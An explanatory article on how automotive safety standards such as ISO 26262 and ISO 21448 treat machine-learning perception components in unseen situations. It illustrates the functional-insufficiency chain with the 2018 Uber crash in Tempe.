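# How automotive safety standards treat machine learning that meets situations absent from its training data

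## Learned components, unseen situations and the standards that apply

Automotive safety standards set out how manufacturers should keep the risk from a vehicle's electronics and software acceptably low. They were originally meant for software that engineers write line by line. Cars now also contain machine-learning components (ML components), such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. These parts of the software learn their behaviour from examples. They are used in driver-assistance functions like automatic emergency braking, and in automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on.

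No training set contains every situation a vehicle can meet on the road, so an ML component will eventually meet an unseen situation, one that differs from everything in its training data in a way that can affect its output. Nobody knows how to eliminate such situations. The standards and the newest vehicle regulations therefore have to address whether some can remain, and under what conditions.

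### How a pedestrian detector learns

A pedestrian detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The input is a camera image. The output is a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian. Engineers collect images from test drives, and annotators draw a box around every person in them. A training program then runs the images through the network, compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes and expresses the mismatch as a number, the loss. It nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a great many times. For images x₁ … xₙ, annotations y₁ … yₙ and weights θ, the program looks for weights that make the average loss small:

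(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nobody gives the program a definition of a pedestrian. The examples take its place.

A network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also works on new images. Engineers check this by holding some images back from training and testing the network on them. The held-back images come from the same cameras, cities and seasons as the training images, so they share the training distribution. The test gives a sound statistical estimate of the average error on further images from that distribution, but it puts no limit on the error for images from anywhere else.

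Average accuracy can hide failures in rare situations, even within the training distribution. If a situation appears in one image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. A detector that failed on it every time would lose, on average, 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

The network still produces an output for an image unlike its training data, and the score is a poor warning that something is wrong. The last step of a typical detector converts a raw number z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so 0 becomes 0.5, 5 becomes 0.993 and −5 becomes 0.007. The raw number depends on which side of a learned boundary the image falls and how far from it, not on how close the image is to any training image. An unusual-looking pedestrian can fall far on the wrong side of that boundary, and the detector then reports an empty road with high confidence.

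*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that networks struggle with rare or novel data and can give high confidence to physically impossible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air. According to the paper, better data can often fix limitations that come from poor training, but others are inherent in how networks work. Engineers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data while the vehicle is running, but its threshold also comes from examples.

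The detector may still work, since networks often cope with things absent from their training data, but there is no reason to count on it.

### Unseen situations and the operational design domain

Every camera frame is new in its exact pixels, but only some differences from the training data cause problems. An unfamiliar coat colour on a pedestrian is probably harmless, while a sheet of plywood that hides everything but the pedestrian's feet may not be. Nobody can be certain in advance which differences will matter.

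Some unseen situations are rare but easy to describe in advance, such as a person in a low wheelchair crossing an unlit road. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it properly. Once someone has written such a case down, engineers can stage, simulate or photograph it, but they are limited by the length of the list of cases.

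Other unseen situations are new combinations of familiar things. The training data may contain rain, dusk, a cyclist, a parked lorry and a reflecting shop window, but never all of them at once. Ten features with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and a million images would cover at most about a tenth of them. Engineers can use simulation to sample such combinations, but not to cover them all.

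Engineers cannot stage or sample situations that nobody thought of. They discover them by driving, by watching vehicles in service or from a crash. In the meantime, they depend on general precautions, such as braking for any solid object, whatever it is.

Whether a given case belongs in this last group is open to dispute, because what counts as unimaginable depends partly on how hard the developers tried to imagine it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road with the person underneath. They write that the company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. They answer that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move off until it has established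 where that person is, which seems right. Although the exact sequence was hard to imagine, it was not hard to imagine that a person could end up under the car.

An ADS can meet situations absent from its training data even within its operational design domain (ODD), which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". Every ADS short of full automation has an ODD, whose conditions can concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself. Suppose a manufacturer specifies city streets, day or night, up to 50 km/h, without snow. A street on which a road crew has just poured concrete meets all of these conditions, but the training data may contain no example like it. Koopman and Widen list a real incident in which a robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, though they do not state what its training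 data contained.

The manufacturer could exclude fresh concrete from the ODD, but somebody would have to think of it first, and the vehicle would then have to recognise fresh concrete to avoid it. Koopman and Widen point out more generally that a human pilot is supposed to judge when conditions are too extreme to fly, whereas a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits and respond acceptably when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its ODD.

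### Four meanings of non-determinism

People often call ML components non-deterministic, and they mean at least four different things by it. Strictly, a system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input and starting state.

Training involves chance. The program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, which may have the same test score but disagree about particular images. This variation ends with training, because the manufacturer normally freezes the weights before installing the network, and every car with that software version has the same ones. Each retraining introduces chance again, and an update can lose an ability that the old version had.

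Parallel hardware can introduce small numerical differences. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order varies from run to run, the result can too. This rarely matters unless a score is right at the threshold for braking. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

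Designers can also add randomness deliberately. Language models normally pick each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, and some motion planners generate random paths and choose the best one. A plain pedestrian detector does not use randomness in this way.

What people most often have in mind, I suspect wrongly named, is behaviour that is perfectly repeatable but hard to predict.

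Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that because AI models are strongly nonlinear, slight variations in the input can change the output significantly. A camera practically never delivers the same pixels twice, so a detector may recognize a pedestrian on one drive and miss the same person on the next. This looks random to an observer, but the network produces the same outputs when the recorded images are run through it again.

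A trained network in a car usually shows this repeatable unpredictability, sometimes with slight numerical variation. Removing every source of randomness from the vehicle would not solve the problem of unseen situations, because a fully deterministic detector that misses an unfamiliar figure will miss it again whenever it receives the same image, in every car in the fleet.

### Risk and the safety case

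If some unseen situations are bound to remain, the danger they bring matters, and ISO defines the terms for describing it. Under ISO's definition, a risk depends on both how likely harm is and how serious it would be. FAME's glossary entry *Residual risk* (2024) reproduces the ISO 26262 definition of residual risk as "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". Risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in a given context according to "valid societal moral concepts", and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.

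Suppose an unseen situation comes up once in a million kilometres, and one encounter in a hundred ends in a serious injury. It then adds one serious injury per 100 million kilometres to the residual risk, though arithmetic alone cannot settle whether that rate is unreasonable. The calculation links two levels of risk that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes: microscopic risk, which belongs to a single scene or scenario, and macroscopic risk, which is the average that society bears, such as a rate of fatal accidents.

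These definitions make safety relative. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an absolute notion, under which no risk is tolerable. They argue that automated driving can only satisfy the relative notion, because developers cannot foresee every scenario in an open world, and a car cautious enough to make up for that would sacrifice the mobility it is meant to provide. They add that the public may well understand "safe" in the absolute sense, and that a law based on that understanding could keep automated vehicles off the road.

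The definition of unreasonable risk does not specify who judges the risk or against what standard. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier regulation for automated lane keeping, risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Standards also differ on what counts as harm. ISO 26262 defines it as injury to people, while UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without human supervision, also includes damage to property, animals and the environment. A robotaxi that freezes in front of a fire engine because it cannot interpret the scene may injure nobody directly. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which definitively led to harm to a person.

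There is no once-in-a-million-kilometres figure for situations that nobody thought of, so a manufacturer who holds that the residual risk is reasonable needs an argument as well as measurements. The written argument is called a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, uses the term "assurance argument".

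For a car with a pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car injures pedestrians no more often than some stated rate within its ODD. Narrower claims support it: that the detector finds nearly all pedestrians in the test images, that the test images represent the ODD, and that radar and cautious speeds limit the damage when the detector misses someone. Each needs its own evidence. Unseen situations most affect the claim that the test images represent the ODD, because no test result can establish it completely.

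### The documents and their legal force

| Document | Date | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation | Voluntary standard |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision | Voluntary standard |
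| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Voluntary specification |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vote in June 2026; still a draft in early December 2026 | Approval of vehicles with an ADS | Binding, once adopted, on countries that apply it |

The standards are voluntary, but they still matter legally. Product-compliance laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, as Nolte and colleagues point out in their paper on AI, and standards help to determine what that is. A manufacturer that ignored ISO 26262 might not break any law by doing so, but might still have to justify the decision after a crash. ISO sells its standards and offers free previews with definitions and tables of contents, so public discussion of the detailed clauses relies heavily on second-hand descriptions in papers.

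UN Regulation No. 185 works differently because it is made under a treaty. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations had approved the rules, but that vote did not bring the regulation into force. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notification. It would take effect the same day, except in countries that have declared that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it yet. Nolte and colleagues note in their review of regulation that the European Union generally treats such UN regulations as mandatory for its member states.

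ISO 26262 defines functional safety narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, although the term is also used more loosely in this field. A detector may miss a person in an unfamiliar costume even though no chip has failed, no programmer has made a mistake and the network has correctly computed its output from its weights. Because nothing has malfunctioned, the case falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) treats functional safety as only one aspect of an automated vehicle's overall safety.

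People sometimes use "functional safety" loosely to mean the whole family of standards and every way in which a vehicle's software can be dangerous. Pavlitska and colleagues come close to this when they apply the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to a network that fails to detect objects in unseen conditions, as though the failure were a malfunction. They have some justification, because ISO acknowledges in ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. These insufficiencies are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO distinguishes them from systematic faults because the measures against them differ.

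## ISO 26262 applied to a neural network that detects pedestrians

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, and it follows the V-model. On the left arm of the V, engineers work from hazards to requirements, then to a design, then to code. On the right arm, they check each result against the corresponding level on the left. Part 3 covers the concept phase, including the hazard analysis. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers software, from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to verification and testing.

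Developers can start applying ISO 26262 to a pedestrian detector as they would to any other software, but they run into difficulty when they have to specify what a pedestrian is.

### Hazard analysis and the integrity level

The hazard analysis starts with the vehicle's behaviour. Analysts list what could go wrong, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian, and rate each hazard on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the classes:

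| Value | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
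| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A hazard with a 0 for severity or controllability needs no integrity level. For other hazards, ISO's lookup table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets QM, for "quality management", meaning ordinary quality processes are enough.

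If the detector controls the brakes of a robotaxi in a city, a pedestrian it misses could die (S3), pedestrians are nearby on almost every trip (E4), and no driver can step in (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If the same network is used for automatic emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver, and the analysts judge that most drivers would brake anyway (C1), the total falls to 8, or ASIL B. In that car, braking hard when no pedestrian is there can rate higher than missing one, because the driver behind has little time to react. Abbaspour and colleagues give certain kinds of unwanted deceleration as examples of ASIL D hazards.

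The software requirements that engineers derive from a hazard inherit its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the engineers have to work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in Part 6 that ISO recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. The paper describes the underlying principle as a belief that rigorous enough development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Engineers don't have to measure how often the software is wrong. This approach suits handwritten programs, because engineers can remove known errors one by one, but a neural network normally still has an error rate above zero in its final test.

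The hazard analysis needs little change for ML, since the consequences of hitting a pedestrian do not depend on how the software works. However, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies a gap in how the analysis covers human behaviour. A driver may stop paying attention because the assistance seems more capable than it is, and this can cause a crash without any malfunction.

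### The missing specification

Engineers next turn the hazard into a safety goal, which they refine into software requirements. For example, the detector might have to report every pedestrian between 5 and 40 metres ahead within 200 milliseconds. This requirement is precise about distance and time but not about what counts as a pedestrian.

Defining a pedestrian as an upright human figure on two legs leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a road worker kneeling over a drain. Engineers can add these exceptions, but the definition would still describe people and wheelchairs, while the software receives only pixel values. A complete specification would have to settle which of all possible images show a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier argument, by Spanfelner and others, that perception may be impossible to specify completely. They also cite psychological evidence that rules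 only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed to capture the rest.

This undermines the V-model, in which engineers check every level against a specification that they assume is complete. The detector has a training set in place of a specification, but a specification also covers cases that nobody has tried. The rule "brake if the gap is under 15 metres" applies to a gap of 14.2 metres even if nobody has tested that distance, whereas 50,000 labelled images define the correct output only for those images. Salay and Czarnecki point out that training cannot count as verification either, because training is what makes the detector agree with the training images.

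Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest rules such as a maximum pedestrian height of nine feet, which would filter out some false detections. Salay and Czarnecki add invariants, which are changes to an image that should not change the network's answer. For example, a photograph that shows a pedestrian still shows one after snow is added. Engineers can apply such a rule to any number of images to generate new ones for training and testing, but only for variations that someone has thought of.

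Salay and Czarnecki call such images known unknowns, because their labels follow from images that developers already have. All other unfamiliar images are unknown unknowns. For these, they suggest, among other things, a "coverage argument", in which developers show that the situations that matter for safety are very probably known ones or variations on them. Errors on the rest would then not affect safety, so some situations could remain unseen. But it is hard to see where the evidence would come from, since it would have to concern situations that nobody has identified. They also suggest backing the argument with a detector for novel inputs and an emergency fallback.

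### Design, traceability and review

In the design phase, engineers divide the software into units small enough to review, and they trace each safety requirement to the unit that fulfils it. In an ordinary program, the programmer can show a reviewer the lines that handle a stopped car. In a neural network, recognising a wheelchair user depends on a great many weights at once, and most of them also help to recognise other things, so engineers can trace the requirement only to the network as a whole.

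Researchers sometimes find parts of a trained network that seem to have distinct functions, but Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange this structure arbitrarily. They therefore recommend that ISO discourage end-to-end designs, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate units to review.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods remain usable when a model has no specification or people cannot interpret it. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. With an interpretable model but no specification, the weighted share is about half (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, it is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification, where many methods involve people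 reading the code.

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable model. Salay and Czarnecki do not score this combination, but a method would have to work under both conditions, so the scores cannot be higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These figures are rough because they rest on two researchers' judgement of each method.

### What code coverage measures in a network

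Part 6 also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

A handwritten rule might brake the car if there is an obstacle ahead, the car is moving faster than 10 km/h and the driver is not already braking. Branch coverage requires two tests, one in which the car brakes and one in which it does not. MC/DC requires four, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which exactly one of them fails. If a test is missing, engineers can tell what was not checked, such as what happens when the driver is already braking. Coverage is informative here because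 the programmer wrote a separate condition for each circumstance.

The code that runs a pedestrian detector is mostly multiplication and addition in loops. A simple version makes only three kinds of decision, apart from when to end a loop:

- if a sum inside the network is negative, replace it with zero
- if a candidate box scores at least 0.5, keep it
- if two boxes that it has kept overlap heavily, delete the one with the lower score.

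A single photograph of two people standing well apart can bring the code's statement and branch coverage to 100 per cent, because it produces all six outcomes of the code's decisions. Some of the sums inside the network are negative and others positive. Most candidate boxes contain road or sky and score low, while several around each person score high. Boxes around the same person overlap, and boxes around different people do not. The photograph can also bring MC/DC to 100 per cent, because each decision has only one condition.

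Once code coverage reaches 100 per cent, testing the network on more photographs cannot raise it. It would stay there even if the network missed a kneeling road worker in the next photograph. Whether the network recognises a pedestrian depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

Researchers have proposed substitutes, including neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures can achieve the purpose of ISO's requirement. That seems optimistic for unseen situations, because a test set can activate every unit at least once and still include almost none of the network's possible patterns of activity. A network with 1,000 units, each either on or off, has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, and a pedestrian unlike those in the training data may well produce one that no test image did.

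### Failed tests, and why a miss is not a fault

A detector that finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set may be respectable by the usual standards of ML. But according to Salay and Czarnecki, each of the 100 misses is serious under ISO 26262 and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. The standard allows hardware a very low failure rate because nobody can prevent every random failure of a chip. It treats software errors on known inputs differently because a programmer can correct them. Engineers can retrain a network on the 100 images it got wrong, but the new version may miss other people.

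A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. It might detect pedestrians partly by detecting zebra crossings, in which case it would pass on every image with a crossing and fail when someone crosses elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki propose a new requirement that developers analyse why each test passed or failed.

If the network misses a pedestrian on the road in a situation absent from its training data, ISO 26262 does not cover the miss, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO states that Part 6 "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. The standard in effect assumes that the intended function, carried out correctly, is good enough for the road.

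Whether a missed pedestrian counts as a malfunction under ISO 26262 depends on how one describes the developers' intention. If they intended to detect every pedestrian, every miss is a malfunction, and no existing detector could comply. No miss is a malfunction if they intended only to install the function that training produced and the computer runs the network correctly. Salay and colleagues leaned towards the first reading in 2017. They treated gaps in a training set as faults and a wrong output as an ordinary software failure, to which ISO's existing failure analysis applies. ISO has since classified such errors as functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. This avoids a demand that nobody can meet, but it allows a manufacturer to comply fully with ISO 26262 without showing anything about how the detector behaves in situations absent from its training data.

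### Repeatable tests and non-determinism

Testing against a specification only works if the tests are repeatable. A test case pairs an input with an expected output for a particular version of the software, and it should produce the same pass or fail result whoever runs it. How much non-determinism reduces repeatability depends on how the term is defined.

Randomness in training does not affect tests of a finished network, but it matters when the network is retrained. The engineer cannot then argue that everything else is unchanged, as a programmer can after correcting one line of code. Salay and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

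Small numerical differences matter when developers test on one computer and install the network on another. A box might score 0.501 on a workstation and 0.499 on the car's own chip, which would reverse the result at a threshold of 0.5. ISO 26262 already helps by requiring developers to test in an environment as close as possible to the target, and to analyse the differences if they test elsewhere.

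A plain pedestrian detector has no deliberate randomness. If it did, passing a test once would be almost useless as evidence, and developers would have to record the random number generator's starting value or repeat each test often enough to estimate a pass rate.

A neural network's behaviour can meet every repeatability requirement and still be hard to predict. Repeatability makes failures easy to study, but even a repeatable pass on one frame may reveal little about how the network will handle the next.

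### The 2017 count of techniques

Salay and colleagues analyzed the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. They searched its ten parts for passages on software components where an ML component would need different treatment. They identified five problem areas: new kinds of hazard, faults peculiar to ML, the use of training sets in place of specifications, the use of ML for whole systems, and the software techniques that the standard requires.

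For the last of these, they counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units. They sorted the 34 by whether they work for an ML component unchanged, work after adaptation or do not apply. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because the tester need not look inside the component. Fault injection also works unchanged, since engineers can change weights at random and observe the effect. A walk-through, in which people read the code together, needs adapting. A rule against using the same variable name twice does not apply because it has no counterpart in a network.

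About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques (13 to 14) did not apply. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied, but mostly at the lower integrity levels.

The percentage is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. Dropping the rule on variable names does not make a network less safe if it has no such variables. Testing against requirements counts as a method that still applies, but Salay and Czarnecki note that it can check only what the partial specification covers. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier to understand, and let developers choose how to achieve it.

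### Later documents and the third edition

ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018 and has since dealt with ML mainly in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its seven-page Annex C is titled "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". Another annex covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, which is where traceability breaks down. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance and set no requirements. ISO assigns malfunctions of AI systems to adapted clauses of ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to an extension of ISO 21448. It considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology.

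ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that it would adapt Part 6 to ML, include guidance on training data and appear no earlier than 2027. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on several draft parts, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes. Voting is due to end in early January 2027. BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles* lists Parts 7, 8 and 9 as open for public comment from the same date in October. The scope of the drafts of Parts 5 and 8 still excludes nominal performance. The new edition may well give developers better instructions for building a detector, but a failure to detect a pedestrian in a situation absent from the training data would still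 fall under ISO 21448.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm see a danger in this division of labour. They report that developers often take a QM rating under ISO 26262 to mean that a component is harmless, and leave it out of further safety analysis. Their counterexample is hands-off driving on motorways, where the car steers and the driver supervises. A perception component checks whether the road is suitable before the driver may let go of the wheel. If it wrongly accepts a road, for example one with poor lane markings, the driver lets go just when the car needs manual steering.

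In their hazard analysis, they rated unintended activation of this feature as QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. In a separate analysis under ISO 21448, they gave the same hazard a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2, which calls for an assessment of the residual risk. They traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the network had learned.

The example shows that the two standards can disagree about the same component, but not how often this leads to danger, because the paper assumes that the residual risk is too high. In ISO 26262's table, S2 and C2 yield QM only in the two lowest exposure classes, so the QM rating also depends on treating the situation as rare. Many situations absent from the training data are rare, so a low exposure rating can exempt a component from ISO 26262's requirements even if it is weak in those situations.

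### Keeping ML out, or adding a conventional checker

A conservative manufacturer could keep ML out of functions with a high integrity level. Salay and Czarnecki propose a milder measure, a decision gate at the start of development where the team must establish whether it needs ML. The gate makes sense for a function that engineers can specify fully, such as limiting how hard the car brakes.

The argument for using ML to recognise pedestrians is that a conventional program would need a description of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody can write. Salay and colleagues conclude that functions of this kind may require ML. Older detectors support this conclusion, since even those that relied on hand-designed image features usually learned from examples how to weigh them. A ban on ML would therefore mostly remove pedestrian detection, leaving cars that comply with the standard but do not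 brake automatically for pedestrians.

The reply is weaker against a combination of ML and a conventional checker, because the checker may only need to detect a solid object in the car's path, which is easier than recognising a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds stops in about 15 metres. A short program could brake for any solid object that radar reports within that distance, whether it is a kneeling worker or a fallen wardrobe. Part 9 of ISO 26262 provides a formal basis for this combination, called ASIL decomposition. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for instance by developing the checker to ASIL D and the network to QM.

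How much the radar program helps depends on how it is combined with the network. Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the radar program misses 5 in 100, independently of each other. If either can trigger the brakes, the car misses 5 in 10,000. If both have to agree, it misses about 6 in 100, which is worse than the network alone. Engineers may still prefer to require agreement because it prevents much of the braking when no pedestrian is there, which is itself a hazard with a high integrity level.

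The independence of redundant recognisers is also easy to overestimate. Salay and colleagues suggest using pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement reveals a possible error. If two recognisers each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If half of each one's misses are shared, because neither training set contains anyone kneeling, both miss the same person once in 200 cases. A radar program is more likely than a second camera network to fail in different situations from the first, which is a good reason to prefer it.

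A simple checker also acts late. It cannot recognise that a small figure on the pavement is a child about to run after a ball, so it cannot slow the car in advance, and at higher speeds the last 15 metres are too short to stop in. Conventional code can also have inadequate nominal performance. Developers of driver-assistance radar have often discarded echoes from stationary objects so that cars do not brake for signs and bridges. Such a program will ignore a person standing still, as specified, even if its developers have met every requirement of ASIL D.

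## ISO 21448 and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software largely worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation, which is the kind of danger ISO 21448 addresses.

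ISO 21448 did not exist when the crash happened. According to ISO's free preview (2022), the standard replaced a preliminary specification from 2019 and covers systems in series-production vehicles. Uber's system was a prototype. The crash is still a useful illustration because investigators published a record of what the software computed in the six seconds before impact.

### The last six seconds

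The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). A human operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test route and had driven itself for about 19 minutes. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane of a road with street lighting. The pedestrian was crossing from the median, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

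Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. From then on, the classification came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and it kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
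| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

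At every change of class except the last, the software therefore predicted that the woman was standing still. If the class stayed the same at the next measurement, the software usually predicted that she would travel along the left lane. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle, immediately assigned the bicycle a goal, and predicted that it would be in the car's path. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she walked about 9 metres across the road between first detection and impact, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that would have shown this.

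The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no explicit goal. It could still predict their path from their speed, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman it struck as one.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. In an emergency, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that an emergency meant any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no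 alert when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, so it would never brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Even without the delay, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up from no braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², more time than was left before impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

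Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

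Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's automated driving system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

### From triggering condition to harm

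ISO 21448 describes a chain of causes that leads from a situation to an injury. It starts when a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system, activates a functional insufficiency. If the insufficiency is in one element of the system, such as a detector, that element passes on inadequate information, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. One or more output insufficiencies can contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. That behaviour causes harm if someone is in a position to be hurt and nobody gains control in time.

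In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the error, and the functional insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy.

NTSB did not use ISO's terms, but the Tempe crash fits the chain well:

| Step | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk |
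| Functional insufficiencies | Unstable classification, loss of tracking history, no provision for people crossing there |
| Output insufficiency | Predictions that she was standing still or would travel along the left lane |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car continued towards her without braking for her |
| Lack of control | The operator was looking down |
| Harm | The pedestrian's death |

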